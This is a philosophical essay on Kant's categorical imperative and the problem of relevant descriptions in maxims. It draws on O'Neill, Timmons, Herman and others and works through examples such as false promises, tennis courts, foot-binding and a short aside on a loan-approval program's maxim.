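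Whether a maxim passes also depends on the interest rate. At 20% interest, lenders can absorb defaults of up to 16.7%, so the maxim for Tuesdays passes as well. It would be odd if cheating a lender became permissible because loans were expensive. At 5% interest, a lender would lose 16 of every 100 lent if 20% of promises were deceitful, which is Sesardić's figure. A promise can therefore be more likely true than false and still be a bad basis for a loan.

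A maxim limited to borrowers born on any one date passes the test, since no more than about 0.3% of borrowers share a birthday. But if all borrowers acted on the maxim for their own birthday, all would default. The test applies to one maxim at a time, so all 366 maxims pass regardless of their combined effect. Singer's reply to John Doe would rule this out, but only given a prior judgement that one birthday is as poor an excuse as another.

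In this example, the test's result depends on how common a circumstance is, which has nothing to do with whether it matters morally. Asking for birth certificates would not protect lenders for long, because the liar, like John Doe, could switch to a rare fact that lenders cannot check.

### Innocent maxims that fail

A false negative is an innocent act whose maxim fails the test. Wieland (2024), in *Kantian Free Riding*, discusses T. M. Scanlon's example, "To avoid waiting for an empty court, I will play tennis on Sunday morning." If everyone did this, the courts would be full and the player would have to wait, which is a practical contradiction. But playing tennis on Sunday morning is clearly not wrong.

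There are many maxims of this kind. In one example, Herman goes to the cinema at six because there are crowds at eight. *False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative* (McCarty 2015) gives the example of someone who plans to withdraw all their savings on April 15th. Another well-known case is a collector who buys clockwork trains and never sells them, which would be impossible if nobody ever sold one. Parfit gives a less comfortable example of poor people who find food by searching through what others have thrown away, which works only because most people do not do it.

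Like the liar's maxim, these maxims pass the test if they include a condition that few people meet. If the tennis player adds "when I was born on 29 February", very few people turn up and the maxim passes, but the addition doesn't affect whether the game is innocent.

Free riding means enjoying a benefit without sharing the work of producing it. Like many innocent acts, it succeeds only because other people do something else. In Wieland's example, a thousand fishers agree to clean a polluted lake, but one stays at home. He reasons that the lake will recover without his help if enough others take part, and that it won't recover even with his help if they don't. Like the tennis player, he relies on others to behave differently. Wood's pessimistic conclusion, which Wieland quotes, is that we can object to the fisher only by appealing to a separate principle that he has a duty to help. If so,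 the universal law test does not distinguish the fisher from the tennis player.

One way to avoid this conclusion is to reword the innocent maxims. Michael Cholbi rewrites the tennis maxim as playing when the courts are available and one's schedule permits. He justifies leaving out Sunday with a counterfactual test, which says that a maxim should include only details that would lead the agent to act differently if they changed. If the courts were empty on Saturday instead, the player would go on Saturday, so Sunday is not part of the maxim.

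Wieland shows that the same test helps slave-owners. Take the maxim "To avoid working, I will take a slave." In a world where everyone keeps slaves, the slave-owner risks being enslaved too, which would defeat the purpose of avoiding work, so the maxim ought to fail. But most slave-owners would behave differently if they could not get away with it, or if others would enslave them in return. By the counterfactual test, these conditions belong in the maxim, and adding them lets it pass. McCarty holds that adding appropriate conditional clauses to innocent maxims does not generate false positives elsewhere. This may be true if someone has already decided which clauses are appropriate, but that decision again depends on which circumstances are morally relevant.

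The philosopher Thomas Pogge keeps the maxim the same but changes the world we imagine. We imagine a world where everyone feels free to play on Sunday morning, rather than one where everyone does. Most people would still rather be in bed or at church, so the courts stay empty. For slavery to fail the test, though, we must imagine people without their moral objections to it, since those objections may be what keeps slavery rare. Wieland asks how anyone could know what people would do in such a different world.

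Wieland's own solution is to check whether the agent's plan depends on what other people want. "I will play on Sunday morning unless too many others also prefer to play then" passes the test, because people who act on it avoid crowding each other out. "I will not help to clean the lake, regardless of what others prefer" fails, because if everyone acted on it the lake would stay polluted. This separates the two cases without assuming a duty to clean lakes. It also implies that it is wrong to plan to play on Sunday regardless of what others prefer. Wieland accepts this and says that such a player is indifferent to other people, though many would think the player has only planned badly.

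Even if Wieland is right about tennis, his solution does not solve the case of the liar born on 29 February. As long as the birthday stays in the maxim, hardly anyone acts on it, so lenders keep lending, whether or not the liar cares what they prefer.

### The reply that tailored maxims are insincere

Many Kantians answer that nobody acts on maxims like John Doe's. *Discussion of Kant's Cases* (2023), a set of course notes on a commentary by the Kant scholar Henry Allison, reports his version of this reply. Kant asks people to test their actual maxims, and Allison says that no one has a maxim as specific as making a false promise to one person on one date. He thinks a maxim is a general policy that someone consciously adopts. John Doe would lie just as readily if his name were Richard Roe, so his name is not part of his policy, and he has added it only to pass the test.

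A related argument excludes names and birthdays even if the liar cares about them. The circumstances in a maxim determine when the agent acts and when he holds back. John Doe's name is always John Doe, so the clause "when my name is John Doe" never stops him from acting, and he might as well leave it out. The argument does not exclude a clause that is true only some of the time, such as "when I am wearing my grandmother's ring", but a liar who puts on the ring before every visit to the bank is plainly insincere.

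The reply is convincing about these cases, and the view that the test applies to individuals supports it. *Individual Maxim Tokens, not Abstract Maxim Types* argues that the categorical imperative should judge each person's own adoption of a maxim rather than a form of words that anybody might adopt. What people can will depends partly on what they believe. For example, someone who knows that perpetual motion machines are impossible cannot will to build one, whereas the seventeenth-century writer John Wilkins could. If this is right, John Doe cannot defend himself by showing that his sentence would pass in the abstract. But a person who sincerely believes that people born on 29 February live under different rules would then have a genuine maxim that includes an irrelevant circumstance.

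More ordinary people can also hold narrow maxims sincerely. One doubt about Allison's claim, mentioned in the course notes, is that people often do think of their bad behaviour as "just this once". Someone who tells one lie to get through a terrible month may mean exactly that. Allison can reply that a plan for a single occasion is not a policy and so is not a maxim. The act would then have no maxim to test unless we find a more general one behind it, and the person may not recognise the one we choose.

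Suppose a father would never lie to a lender except to pay for his child's treatment, and the disease affects one family in ten thousand. His maxim is general, he has adopted it consciously, and the illness really is his reason. With loans at 5% interest, lending continues and the maxim passes. If the disease affected one family in ten, lending would stop and the same maxim would fail, although the father's reasons and the lender's loss would be the same. People disagree about whether he may lie, but few would think the answer depends on how many other children are ill. Requiring sincerity does not solve this problem, because he is already sincere.

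Even an honest person can describe the same intention in several ways. Vaccarino Bremner quotes Wood's remark that people can describe their intentions in more or less detail "not artificially but quite accurately". A borrower can truthfully say that he meant to deceive a lender, or a large bank, or a large bank that would never miss the money. The tennis player is sincere too, since some people really do want to play only on Sunday morning, but their maxim still fails the test.

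The hardest case for the reply is a sincere maxim that leaves something out. In *Intention*, Anscombe imagines that the man pumping the poisoned water does not care about the poison. He wants his pay and is only doing his usual job. His pumping kills the people in the house, but "When I am at work, pump water to earn my wages" may still be an honest statement of his maxim. Everyone could act on that maxim, and he has not tailored it to pass the test.

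## Letting the agent's own maxim decide

O'Neill accepts that the indifferent pumper's maxim is the one to test. In *Acting on Principle* (1975, second edition 2013), she answered Anscombe's objection by saying that, of all the true descriptions of an act, the relevant one is the one the agent acts on. She thought Kant had built this answer into his test, because the test applies to maxims and a maxim is the principle of a particular person at a particular time. Anscombe had been her tutor at Oxford. In the second edition's introduction, O'Neill says that Anscombe's discussions of act descriptions influenced her deeply, although she had reservations about Anscombe's conclusions.

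Other philosophers looked for a rule that would determine which features of an act are relevant independently of the agent's intention. David Lyons, writing about utilitarianism in 1965, counted a feature as relevant only if it affected the act's consequences. By that rule, it does not matter that a statement is a lie if the lie makes no difference to what happens. Milkman (1979), in *The Problem of Relevant Descriptions*, explains that O'Neill rejected this solution because only utilitarians can use it. In O'Neill's own answer, the agent's intention determines which features are relevant, so no list of them is needed.

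An agent can intend one act under several descriptions. Someone may intend to raise a gun, to fire it and to kill an enemy, and O'Neill would test all three maxims. Testing each intended description deals with one version of the pump case. If the man wants the household dead, he intends to move his arm and also to poison them, so he cannot defend himself by saying that everyone may move their arms. He does not intend to cast a shadow on the rockery, so nobody needs to test that description. Milkman asks what happens if the whole act is obligatory but one of its parts is forbidden, as when someone can save a life only by telling a lie. O'Neill conceded that Kant's theory may give bad guidance, or none, when duties conflict in this way.

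### What belongs to the maxim

To find out whether a feature belongs to someone's maxim, we can ask whether they would still have acted had they believed it was absent. Cholbi used a version of this counterfactual test on the tennis player, and O'Neill had used the same idea in 1975. Her example is a red-haired man called Ignatz MacGillycuddy, who plans to rob the bank exactly northeast of his house at 5 p.m. on Thursday. He can easily will that everyone who fits this description do the same. O'Neill replies that an honest robber knows his project is "not really contingent upon these specifications", since he would still rob the bank if his hair were brown or if it were four o'clock.

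This test removes John Doe's name from his maxim but keeps his shortage of money, because he would not have lied if he had plenty. The result is the ordinary false promise maxim, which fails.

Suppose an honest borrower needs a van for her work and promises to repay the loan out of her earnings. She too would have made her promise under another name. But she would not have made it if she had expected to be unable to repay, so her maxim is "When I need money and expect to be able to repay it, promise to repay, in order to get a loan". Everyone could act on that, and lenders would go on lending. The expectation of repaying is part of her maxim because she cares about it, so nobody has to put it on a list. John Doe may also expect to have money next month, but he would lie either way, so the expectation is not part of his maxim.

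The counterfactual test also lets in features that help the liar. John Doe would not have lied to a lender who was sure to see through him. If "when the lender will believe me" is one of his circumstances, the universal version has people lying only where lies work, which is how Wieland's slave-owners escaped. A reply can be drawn from O'Neill's view that someone who intends an act also intends whatever it needs to succeed, along with its normal and predictable results. The liar therefore intends to be believed, and he cannot also intend a world in which nobody believes borrowers. So we also need to ask whether the agent is responding to a feature or counting on it. John Doe responds to his shortage of money and counts on the lender's trust. The distinction is harder to draw for a thief who had not thought of stealing until he saw an unlocked car, because the unlocked door both prompts the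 theft and makes it possible.

Milkman calls O'Neill's solution "deontic egoism", the view that a description is relevant because it is the agent's own. He says it would let one murderer claim that the relevant description of his act was "done at 3 P.M." and another choose "done on a Sunday". This is unfair to O'Neill, since agents cannot choose their maxims after the fact, and a man who murders on a Sunday would usually have been just as willing to do it on a Monday. Milkman's better example is a person who resolves to make only one false promise in a lifetime. If everybody did that, he says, promises would be more reliable than they are now. If this person really would refuse to make a second false promise, the limit is part of their maxim, and the counterfactual test cannot remove it.

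### Underlying principles and constructivism

O'Neill later changed her account of maxims. According to Timmons, in *Decision Procedures, Moral Criteria, and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions*, the maxims in her *Constructions of Reason* are fundamental intentions. They describe the agent's act and circumstances in fairly general terms and guide the agent in forming more specific intentions. The honest borrower's maxim might be to take on only debts she can pay, which she carries out through specific intentions such as filling in the form and ringing the bank on Tuesday.

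On this account, most circumstances need not go into a maxim. O'Neill (1998), in *Content*, gives the examples "Tell the truth", which does not prescribe what to say or to whom, and "Pay your debts", which leaves open how to pay. People adapt the principle to each case. Timmons objects that underlying intentions also come at different levels of generality, and that O'Neill gives no way to settle on one. John Doe's deepest principle could be to make false promises when short of money, to deceive people who trust him, or just to look after himself, which everyone could do without contradiction.

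The same book develops the constructivist side of her view. Constructivists hold that moral principles are those that result from a suitable procedure of practical reasoning, so there are no separate moral facts for the procedure to discover. In *Consistency in action* (1990), a chapter of *Constructions of Reason*, O'Neill contrasts Kant's test with Singer's, Hare's and the golden rule. These all depend on what somebody wants or would accept, so a suitable change in human desires could make any type of act acceptable. Kant's formula does not mention desires. O'Neill (1998) writes in *Fundamental principles* that it depends on "what can be willed for all", not on what everyone does or would will. She uses the constructivist label herself in *Bounds of Justice*, where she refers readers to another of her books, subtitled "A Constructive Account of Practical Reasoning".

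A constructivist of this kind could say that a circumstance is morally relevant when adding it to a maxim changes whether everyone can act on that maxim. The procedure would then determine relevance, and no list would be needed beforehand. But adding "born on 29 February" to a maxim of making false promises changes the result, so that circumstance would also be relevant for anyone who sincerely acted on such a maxim.

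### Sincere mistakes and self-deception

In Sophocles' play, Oedipus marries the widowed queen of Thebes without knowing that she is his mother. His maxim is to marry a widow who is free to marry. He holds it sincerely, and there is nothing wrong with it. But it leaves out that she is his mother, which most people would say is the most important fact about the marriage.

The counterfactual test partly explains what went wrong. Oedipus had left Corinth because an oracle said he would marry his mother, and he would have refused the queen if he had known who she was. His maxim therefore contains an unspoken condition that the bride is not his mother. The test has to ask about his beliefs because he married her even though this condition was not met. The explanation also depends on whether maxims begin "When you are in circumstances C", as *Kantian Maxims and Lying* recommends, or "When you believe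 you are in circumstances C". Oedipus follows his maxim perfectly if it has the belief wording. With the recommended wording, his maxim does not cover this marriage, though he thinks it does, so O'Neill can say that his maxim did not match his situation and that he made a mistake by his own standards.

This explanation does not work for people whose standards are the problem. For centuries, many mothers in China bound their daughters' feet so that the girls would marry well. Imagine one who had her own feet bound as a child and is glad of it. She knows that binding hurts, but she thinks of the pain much as other parents think of the pain of pulling a tooth. She would bind the feet just as readily if it were painless, so by the counterfactual test the pain is not part of her maxim. Her maxim also passes the universalisation test, because daughters still find husbands even where every mother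 does this, and she can will that her own mother had done the same. She already has all the facts, so more information would not correct her.

The indifferent pumper is a similar case. He cares only about his wages, but O'Neill counts predictable results as intended, so on her account he intends the deaths in the house. This does not make his maxim fail. If everyone did their usual job whether or not someone had poisoned the materials, he would be very unlikely to be poisoned himself, because poisoned wells are rare, and he could still earn his wages and spend them.

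Agents also deceive themselves. Kant wrote that maxims often reflect a person's ignorance or inclinations. Suppose the woman buying the van has stopped opening letters from her bank, and tells herself that a large order will arrive before the loan is due. She would describe her maxim as the honest borrower's. If she would have made the promise even without hope of the order, she is acting on John Doe's maxim. But she has to judge that herself, and she has the strongest motive to get it wrong. A friend who has watched her ignore the letters might judge it better.

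In passages that Milkman quotes, O'Neill tells agents to review their knowledge of the facts and the credentials of their informants, and to act attentively and with forethought. Once they have taken all reasonable care to avoid ignorance, bias and self-deception, they can do nothing more to find out whether their maxim fits the situation.

Timmons doubts that O'Neill can justify this advice. Nobody deciding whether to keep a promise needs to know which processes in their brain will produce the action. Agents need to learn only the morally relevant facts they don't know, and identifying those facts seems to require an account of relevance, which O'Neill does without. She could answer by applying the counterfactual test again and telling people to look into any fact that would change their decision if they knew it. The van buyer would then open her letters, and nobody would have to learn about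 their brain processes. This answer fails for the mother who binds her daughter's feet, because no fact she could look up would change her decision.

### Deciding rightly and acting rightly

In her fullest reply to these cases, O'Neill limits what Kant's test is for. She distinguishes contexts of action, in which a person has to decide what to do, from contexts of assessment, in which someone judges the act with a spectator's advantages. In a context of action, she says, agents "cannot do better than to act on carefully vetted maxims". Others may discover that a maxim was inappropriate, but the agent cannot, so morality cannot require the agent to do so. She concludes that Kant's theory is about "how to decide rightly rather than whether acts are right".

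Philosophers call this the difference between subjective and objective rightness. An act is objectively right if it is right whatever anybody thinks of it. Timmons calls an act weakly subjectively right if the agent honestly believes it is objectively right, and strongly subjectively right if that belief is also rational. Oedipus's marriage was subjectively right in both senses but objectively wrong. The foot-binding is subjectively right in the weak sense. Whether it is also right in the strong sense depends on whether a reasonable person in the mother's position would have questioned the custom. Timmons thinks O'Neill's version of the test, because it is a rational method, can show that an act is strongly subjectively right, but not that it is objectively right.

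Milkman thinks this gives up most of what Kant was aiming at. He argues that if a theory requires only honesty, then any honest description is as good as any other, and the theory has removed the problem of relevance without solving it. The first claim is too strong, because someone who honestly describes his plan as a false promise still fails the universal law test, so the description still matters. But Milkman is right that the theory has no way to correct an honest description. If one parent sees foot-binding as care and another sees it as maiming, both may decide rightly, and O'Neill's test cannot show that either is mistaken.

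O'Neill admitted that Kant's theory of right gives no method for choosing the relevant description in a context of assessment. She regarded the lack "with some detachment", because she thought contexts of decision and action mattered most for the moral life. But people also spend much of that life making assessments, as when they advise friends, bring up children, sit on juries, or think about what they did last week so as to do better next time. A mother deciding whether to bind her daughter's feet might first ask whether her own mother was right to bind hers, and O'Neill's account does not help her answer that. Timmons tries to say what makes acts objectively right, and looks to the Humanity formula for the answer.

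### Acts that do not exist yet

In later work, O'Neill questions whether someone deciding what to do faces Anscombe's problem at all. She starts from the distinction between determinant and reflective judgement in Kant's *Critique of Judgment*. In determinant judgement, a person already has a concept and asks whether it applies, as when someone sees a bird and checks whether it is a chaffinch. In reflective judgement, the person has no concept yet and looks for one, as when someone sees a bird and tries to work out what kind it is. O'Neill points out that Kant was distinguishing kinds of theoretical judgement, and that in both kinds there is already something to judge.

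An act cannot be judged as a particular act before anyone has done it. Vaccarino Bremner quotes O'Neill's remark that "we cannot pick out future act-tokens", meaning particular acts. A spectator at the pump can describe one act in many ways, whereas an agent starts with a description, such as "repay the loan by Friday", and has to produce an act that fits it. O'Neill borrows Aristotle's term and calls the descriptions in a principle formal causes of action, which guide an act by giving it its shape. On this view, noticing the salient features of a situation is important, but only as a preliminary.

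This account explains the act part of a maxim well. It explains the circumstances much less well, because the situation exists before the agent decides anything. When the honest borrower asks whether she is in a position to repay, her accounts already exist, and she can read them well or badly. There is also a choice among true descriptions of those accounts, as there was with the man at the pump.

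Vaccarino Bremner's point that seeing "bullying" rather than "teasing" already guides the response raises the same difficulty. Suppose a teacher mistakes bullying for teasing. Everybody could act on her maxim of leaving children alone when they are only teasing each other, and she made the mistake that matters before the test began. Vaccarino Bremner also notes that O'Neill allowed in 1975 that a maxim could be "inappropriate to the situation", and asks how this fits with O'Neill's view that appraising situations is no part of practical judgement. O'Neill can reply that appraisal may be an indispensable preliminary to practical judgement without being part of it. But then appraisal needs standards of its own, which the agent's maxim cannot supply.

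### What would count as a machine's maxim

O'Neill's solution can be used on a machine only if the machine has something that counts as its maxim. Singh's program does not need one of its own, because it tests whatever circumstances, act and goal a person enters. If nobody acts on what the person enters, O'Neill's reason for treating its details as relevant does not apply.

The counterfactual test is easier to carry out on a machine that acts, such as a program that approves loans, than on a person. Engineers can rerun the program with only the applicant's name changed, but nobody can rerun John Doe's decision. If the program's decision changes, it is responding to the name, whatever its designers intended. The program's goal is harder to establish. The practical reading requires a goal, but rerunning the program with different inputs may not reveal it. Engineers could use the lender's goal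 of making a profit, but they would then be testing the lender's maxim, not the program's.

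## Respect for persons as the source of moral relevance

Someone who asks whether it was right to bind a girl's feet wants to know about the binding as well as the mother's sincerity. Timmons thinks Kant can answer this question if we don't rely on the universal law test alone. On his reading, the Formula of Universal Law gives people a way to reach moral decisions, and the Humanity formula specifies which features make acts right or wrong. Those features belong in the maxim whether or not the agent has noticed them.

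### Criterion and decision procedure

Timmons takes his central distinction from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. A criterion of right action specifies what makes acts right or wrong, and a decision procedure is a method for finding out which acts are right or wrong. A good procedure must be reliable and usable by people with ordinary abilities, but it need not mention the criterion. Suppose the right act is always the one that produces the most happiness, but people are bad at predicting what will make everyone happy. If they would produce more happiness by minding their own business, "look after yourself" is a good procedure for them, although it is not what makes their acts right.

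Timmons objects to the common assumption that each of Kant's formulas provides both a criterion of rightness and a procedure for moral judgement. He argues that a maxim's being universalisable is a different property from an act's respecting humanity, even if the two always go together. If Kant had only one criterion, at most one of these formulas can state it. Kant's descriptions of the Formula of Universal Law suit a procedure, since he calls it a "canon" for moral judgement and compares it to a compass. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), by contrast, he uses the Humanity formula to derive many duties, mostly by asking how kinds of act affect people's humanity.

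In the false promise example, the borrower discovers that the act is wrong by finding that it would not work if everyone did it. For Timmons, the act is wrong because it manipulates the lender and interferes with his autonomy. Timmons's explanation is closer to how people ordinarily think about lying, since a deceived lender is unlikely to complain that the borrower's policy could not be a universal law.

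### Which features the Humanity formula makes relevant

The problem of relevant descriptions affects only theories in which the verdict on an act depends on how the act is described. Act utilitarianism avoids it, because an act produces the same amount of happiness under any description. But every moral theory needs an account of which features make acts right or wrong, and Timmons argues that this account is the only basis for choosing among descriptions.

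Timmons considers whether purely formal rules could determine moral relevance instead. The principle that people ought to do only what they can do excludes some facts. For example, we cannot hold it against a man in a wheelchair that an able-bodied person in his place could have saved a drowning child. A ban on proper names would exclude John Doe's excuse. But such rules settle little, and neither of these settles whether a birthday matters. He agrees with Hare that anyone who calls a feature morally relevant is "already in the moral business".

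Kant uses "humanity" to mean, roughly, people's capacity to act for reasons and to choose goals they think worth pursuing. It includes autonomy, which Timmons explains as the capacity to act for reasons that do not come from one's desires. Timmons thinks it plausible that any fully rational agent would value this capacity and whatever sustains it. Different kinds of agent need different things to sustain it. Human beings are animals that need to stay alive and live with others, so Kant's duties cover the body and social life as well as reasoning. Kant forbids suicide, drunkenness, lying, envy and malice, and requires people to develop their talents and help others in need.

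Timmons reads this system of duties as a partial list of relevant descriptions. The fact that an act is a lie always counts against it, although something else may outweigh it. This gives Kant's theory a constant core of relevant features, of the kind that Dancy rejects. Other features matter only when they affect humanity. A person's age is usually irrelevant, but it matters to how much they should save, because it affects how long the savings must last.

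According to Timmons, a maxim should mention "all and only" the features that are morally relevant. John Doe therefore has to leave out his name, and the liar born on 29 February has to leave out his birthday, even if he sincerely thinks it matters. The indifferent pumper has to include the deaths he causes, and the mother has to include her daughter's pain and lifelong difficulty walking. The list also helps some innocent people. Sunday morning has no bearing on anyone's humanity, so the tennis player can leave it out, and the maxim "play tennis to get some exercise" passes easily.

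### Whether the two formulas agree

Kant wrote that his formulas are "at bottom the same", which seems to conflict with giving them different roles. Timmons answers that they have different meanings but must always agree. He says that once a maxim contains the right features, the universal law test is an infallible indicator of whether the act is right, because those features are the ones that bear on humanity and because the test makes people set aside their own desires and look at the act impartially. He admits that this account of the connection is rough.

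Timmons says that false positives do not arise on his view, because people may add only relevant details to their maxims. This restriction excludes names and birthdays, but it does not resolve the case of the father who lies to a lender to pay for his child's treatment. The child's illness bears directly on humanity, so it has to stay in the maxim, and on the practical reading the verdict still depends on how common the disease is. If respect for humanity requires the same verdict whether the disease is rare or common, the test gets one of these cases wrong.

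The case of the murderer at the door raises a similar problem. Timmons says the householder's maxim should mention both the lie and the innocent life it would save, and that everyone could presumably act on this maxim. Korsgaard's argument supports this conclusion only if the murderer hides his purpose, but the person in the house is in no less danger if he announces it.

Timmons does not commit to the practical reading, so these cases do not refute him. He also allows that complicated cases may require testing several maxims in turn. He still needs a version of the test whose verdicts do not depend on how many children are ill or whether a murderer has announced his plans.

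### Rules of moral salience

A correct list of relevant features is useless to someone who does not notice when it applies. Herman's rules of moral salience, which O'Neill thought left the categorical imperative with little role, are meant to explain how people notice such features. Herman introduced the rules in *The Practice of Moral Judgment*, a 1985 paper reprinted in her 1993 book of the same name. Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, gives their form as "*x* is morally salient", where *x* is an ordinary feature such as telling a lie or taking someone's property.

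These rules impose no duties, so "Lying is morally salient" directs a person's attention to lies without settling whether any particular lie is wrong. Suppose an assistant is about to tell a caller that her boss is out, when he is sitting beside her. If she has learned the rule, she notices that this would be a lie, and her maxim becomes "When my boss does not want to talk, lie to the caller to save him trouble". If she has not learned it, she might test "When my boss does not want to talk, say something polite to end the call", which everyone could do. Even if the test works perfectly, its result could differ between the two maxims.

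Children learn the rules as they grow up. *A Kantian Approach to Education for Moral Sensitivity* (Formosa, 2021) quotes Herman as saying that people acquire them "as elements in a moral education" and that they "structure an agent's perception of his situation". A child whose parents object when he takes his sister's toys learns to see some things as belonging to other people. When he later considers whether to take a bicycle from outside a shop, he already sees it as someone else's without having to work this out. Herman keeps the rules simple and leaves out most of the exceptions because the rules are meant to guide ordinary people's attention.

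Tsu reports that the Humanity formula determines which features get a rule. A feature qualifies if it bears on treating people as ends. Herman and Timmons therefore largely agree about what is relevant, and Timmons says he found hints of his own proposal in Herman's essays. Herman also explains how relevant features get into people's maxims.

Tsu argues that people need more than these rules and can also manage without them. A man promises his girlfriend that he will wear yellow shoelaces on their date. There is no rule about shoelaces, but Herman could say that a rule about promises covers them. Tsu replies that the man may be committed to keeping promises and still be too tired after work to notice his shoelaces. This is true, but it shows only that people can fail to apply a rule they have learned. When his girlfriend reminds him, the rule explains why he goes to change them.

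Tsu's more serious objection is that the rules sometimes pick out features that do not matter. Causing pain is usually salient, but not when a nurse draws blood for a cholesterol test. Nor is lying salient in a game of bluffing. On Herman's account, such a mistake may do little harm, because the universal law test comes afterwards. If every player lies to win a bluffing game, the game continues and some bluffs still succeed, so the maxim passes. But Tsu is right that moral perception must involve more than rules with exceptions, contrary to Herman's claim that these rules "constitute the structure of moral sensitivity".

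Formosa thinks she also overestimates how much of this sensitivity consists of rules and underestimates the role of emotion. Someone who has cultivated sympathy may see at once that a friend is upset, while someone in a rage may miss it despite knowing every rule. He adds that people can be too sensitive, like the "fantastically virtuous" person Kant mocked, who treats even petty details as moral questions. An upbringing can therefore go wrong by making too many things salient as well as too few.

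### What makes these the right rules

If people simply absorb the rules from their parents, it is unclear why the features the rules pick out should be the ones that matter. Herman answers by appealing to people's awareness that the moral law binds them, which Kant called the "fact of reason" in his *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). As Vaccarino Bremner explains Herman's view, this awareness makes people conscious of themselves as moral agents, and so draws their attention to the conditions of human agency. For example, people cannot choose well when someone has deceived them, and can hardly choose at all when someone is holding a gun to their head, so it makes sense for the rules to pick out deception and threats.

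Vaccarino Bremner finds little support for this in Kant's text. Kant introduces the fact of reason in an argument that leads directly to the Formula of Universal Law, which he calls the "Fundamental Law of Pure Practical Reason". He does not mark any step from a broader moral law to this narrower formula, so by "moral law" he may just mean the formula. If so, the moral law cannot give the rules a separate foundation. O'Neill also disputes Herman's reading, because she thinks the passages are about the status of practical reason and have nothing to do with judgement.

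Herman can reply that the moral law includes more than any one formula, and Vaccarino Bremner has some sympathy with that. A simpler reply is to base the rules directly on the Humanity formula. Kant accepted that formula and used it to derive duties about lying, helping and much else. This second reply gives up Herman's use of the fact of reason, but it keeps her account of how people notice things and gives a reason to think some rules are better than others.

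### Learning the wrong rules

A mother who binds her daughter's feet has also had a moral education. It may have taught her to treat disobedience and an unmarried daughter's prospects as salient, but not the girl's pain during the binding. She could apply the universal law test faithfully all her life without correcting this error.

In *Moral Literacy*, Herman (1997) accepts that everyone starts with some faulty values, because parents pass on their own failings and teach some values that come from unjust institutions. But she compares moral competence to literacy. People learn to read in a particular language, from particular books, and can then read things their teachers never showed them. She thinks people similarly learn morality in a local form but acquire a more general ability to recognise and use moral knowledge.

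Herman's main example is a man whose parents were psychologically abusive. As an adult he seeks people's trust and then betrays it, taking a pleasure in their distress that he does not admit to himself. He is puzzled that his relationships keep going wrong. Herman rejects the excuse that his childhood prevents him from seeing what he does. The man behaves decently in most of his dealings with people, and probably keeps promises and tells the truth, so he knows what a moral reason is. She says that after a certain point we expect a normal person "to recognize patterns and to take seriously the complaints of others". His pleasure also matters because it shows that he acts from motives of his own. If someone caused similar pain out of obsessive anxiety, Herman would call the conduct faulty but not cruel.

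This is a good answer for a person whose faults are unusual in their society. The man has friends and lovers who can tell him that he is hurting them, and they have learned better values than he has. But the mother's neighbours all bind their daughters' feet. Her daughter complains, but children also complain when a parent pulls out a tooth, and the mother needs a way to know which complaints to take seriously.

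Herman could ask the mother how binding her daughter's feet differs from breaking her arm to please a future husband, which the mother presumably would not do. The mother will answer that binding is more like pulling a tooth. On the Humanity formula this is a bad comparison, because a girl who has lost a tooth can still do everything she did before, whereas a girl with bound feet cannot walk far or run from danger. This difference gives a critic a definite objection, which O'Neill's test did not, though it may not persuade the mother.

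Engstrom (2011), in *Herman on Moral Literacy*, asks how closely moral literacy is related to the basic moral capacity that underlies it. If that capacity is enough for people to correct what they have learned, upbringing has less influence than Herman suggests in her lectures. Otherwise, some people may have no way of discovering their mistakes, which makes it hard to blame them.

People with a corrupt education can misapply even the Humanity formula. Vaccarino Bremner cites the philosopher Charles Mills on how racist bias has affected its application. Someone can sincerely believe that all persons deserve respect but have learned to see only some people as full persons, and nothing in the formula's wording will correct that mistake.

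### Revising maxims through reflective judgement

Herman herself raised a version of this problem against particularists, which she called "the problem of new saliences". If being moral means seeing situations correctly, people need some way to criticise how they see. The philosopher John McDowell, who holds such a view, suggests that a badly brought-up person would need something like a conversion, and Dancy wrote that for most of us "it is probably too late".

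Vaccarino Bremner thinks Kant offers a more gradual kind of correction in reflective judgement, the search for a concept or rule to fit a particular thing. O'Neill excludes reflective judgement from decisions about what to do. In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Kant describes how naturalists use it. They start with a general maxim, such as "nature does nothing in vain", as a guide to investigation. When they examine an organism, they find that its parts sustain one another. They use this observation to give the general maxim content, and form a more specific maxim, which is to ask what each part does for the rest.

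Her moral example is a dinner between two friends, Marisol and Lamar. Lamar has just lost his job, and Marisol spends the evening talking excitedly about her new career opportunities. Her maxim is to share good news with a friend, which seems permissible and which she may see as part of being a good friend. Then she notices that Lamar is uncomfortable, realises that she has been bragging, and changes how she behaves. She has revised her maxim and learned something about what friendship requires.

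Kant's text gives this proposal some support. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* he says that ethics leads to questions about how to apply a maxim in particular cases, that judgement answers them by supplying a further maxim, and that "one can always ask for yet another principle". If so, the list of relevant features can never be complete, and Kant did not expect it to be. Vaccarino Bremner acknowledges that Kant never fully worked out the role of reflective judgement in morality, since the third *Critique* is mainly about nature and beauty. According to the Berkley Center's *Barbara Herman’s Visit to the Moral Innovation Seminar*, Herman similarly suggests in her later work that some duties require people to work out for themselves how to fulfil them.

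Whole societies can also revise their descriptions. Members of a women's collective at Cornell University coined the term "sexual harassment" after comparing their experiences. Vaccarino Bremner points out that a woman who had thought of her own behaviour as "poorly contained rage" could now describe it as fighting back against a harasser. The harasser's conduct was already morally relevant before the term existed, but it was hard to put into a maxim without a word for it.

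New words can also hide what matters. American officials called the torture of prisoners "enhanced interrogation", which made the pain easier to overlook. Marisol's revision could be a mistake too. Lamar may be uncomfortable because everyone has been tiptoeing around him for a week, and he may be grateful to hear about somebody else's job. Reflective judgement therefore needs a standard for telling improvements from mistakes. Vaccarino Bremner says that moral ideas can guide reflective judgement, and that the idea of humanity might direct Marisol's attention to Lamar's feelings. That is reasonable, but it means that respect for persons still determines which features are relevant, and reflective judgement explains how people discover them.

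The proposal improves on Herman's account of the mother. Suppose she meets a woman whose parents never bound her feet, and who walks to market by herself every morning. The mother may then see for the first time what her daughter will lose. She needs an experience that does not fit her existing description of foot-binding, and she has to be willing to take it seriously, but she does not need a conversion.

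### What the universal law test adds

Timmons, Herman and Vaccarino Bremner all put moral content into the maxim before anyone tests it, which invites a charge of circularity. If the borrower must already know that deception fails to respect the lender, it is hard to see what he learns by imagining a world in which everyone makes false promises.

Singer made the opposite charge, calling the Humanity formula "absolutely useless" because he thought people could apply it only after deciding by some other standard what was wrong. In his view, people first decide that an act is wrong and then say that it uses someone merely as a means, never the reverse. If both charges are correct, each formula depends on the other, so neither can be applied.

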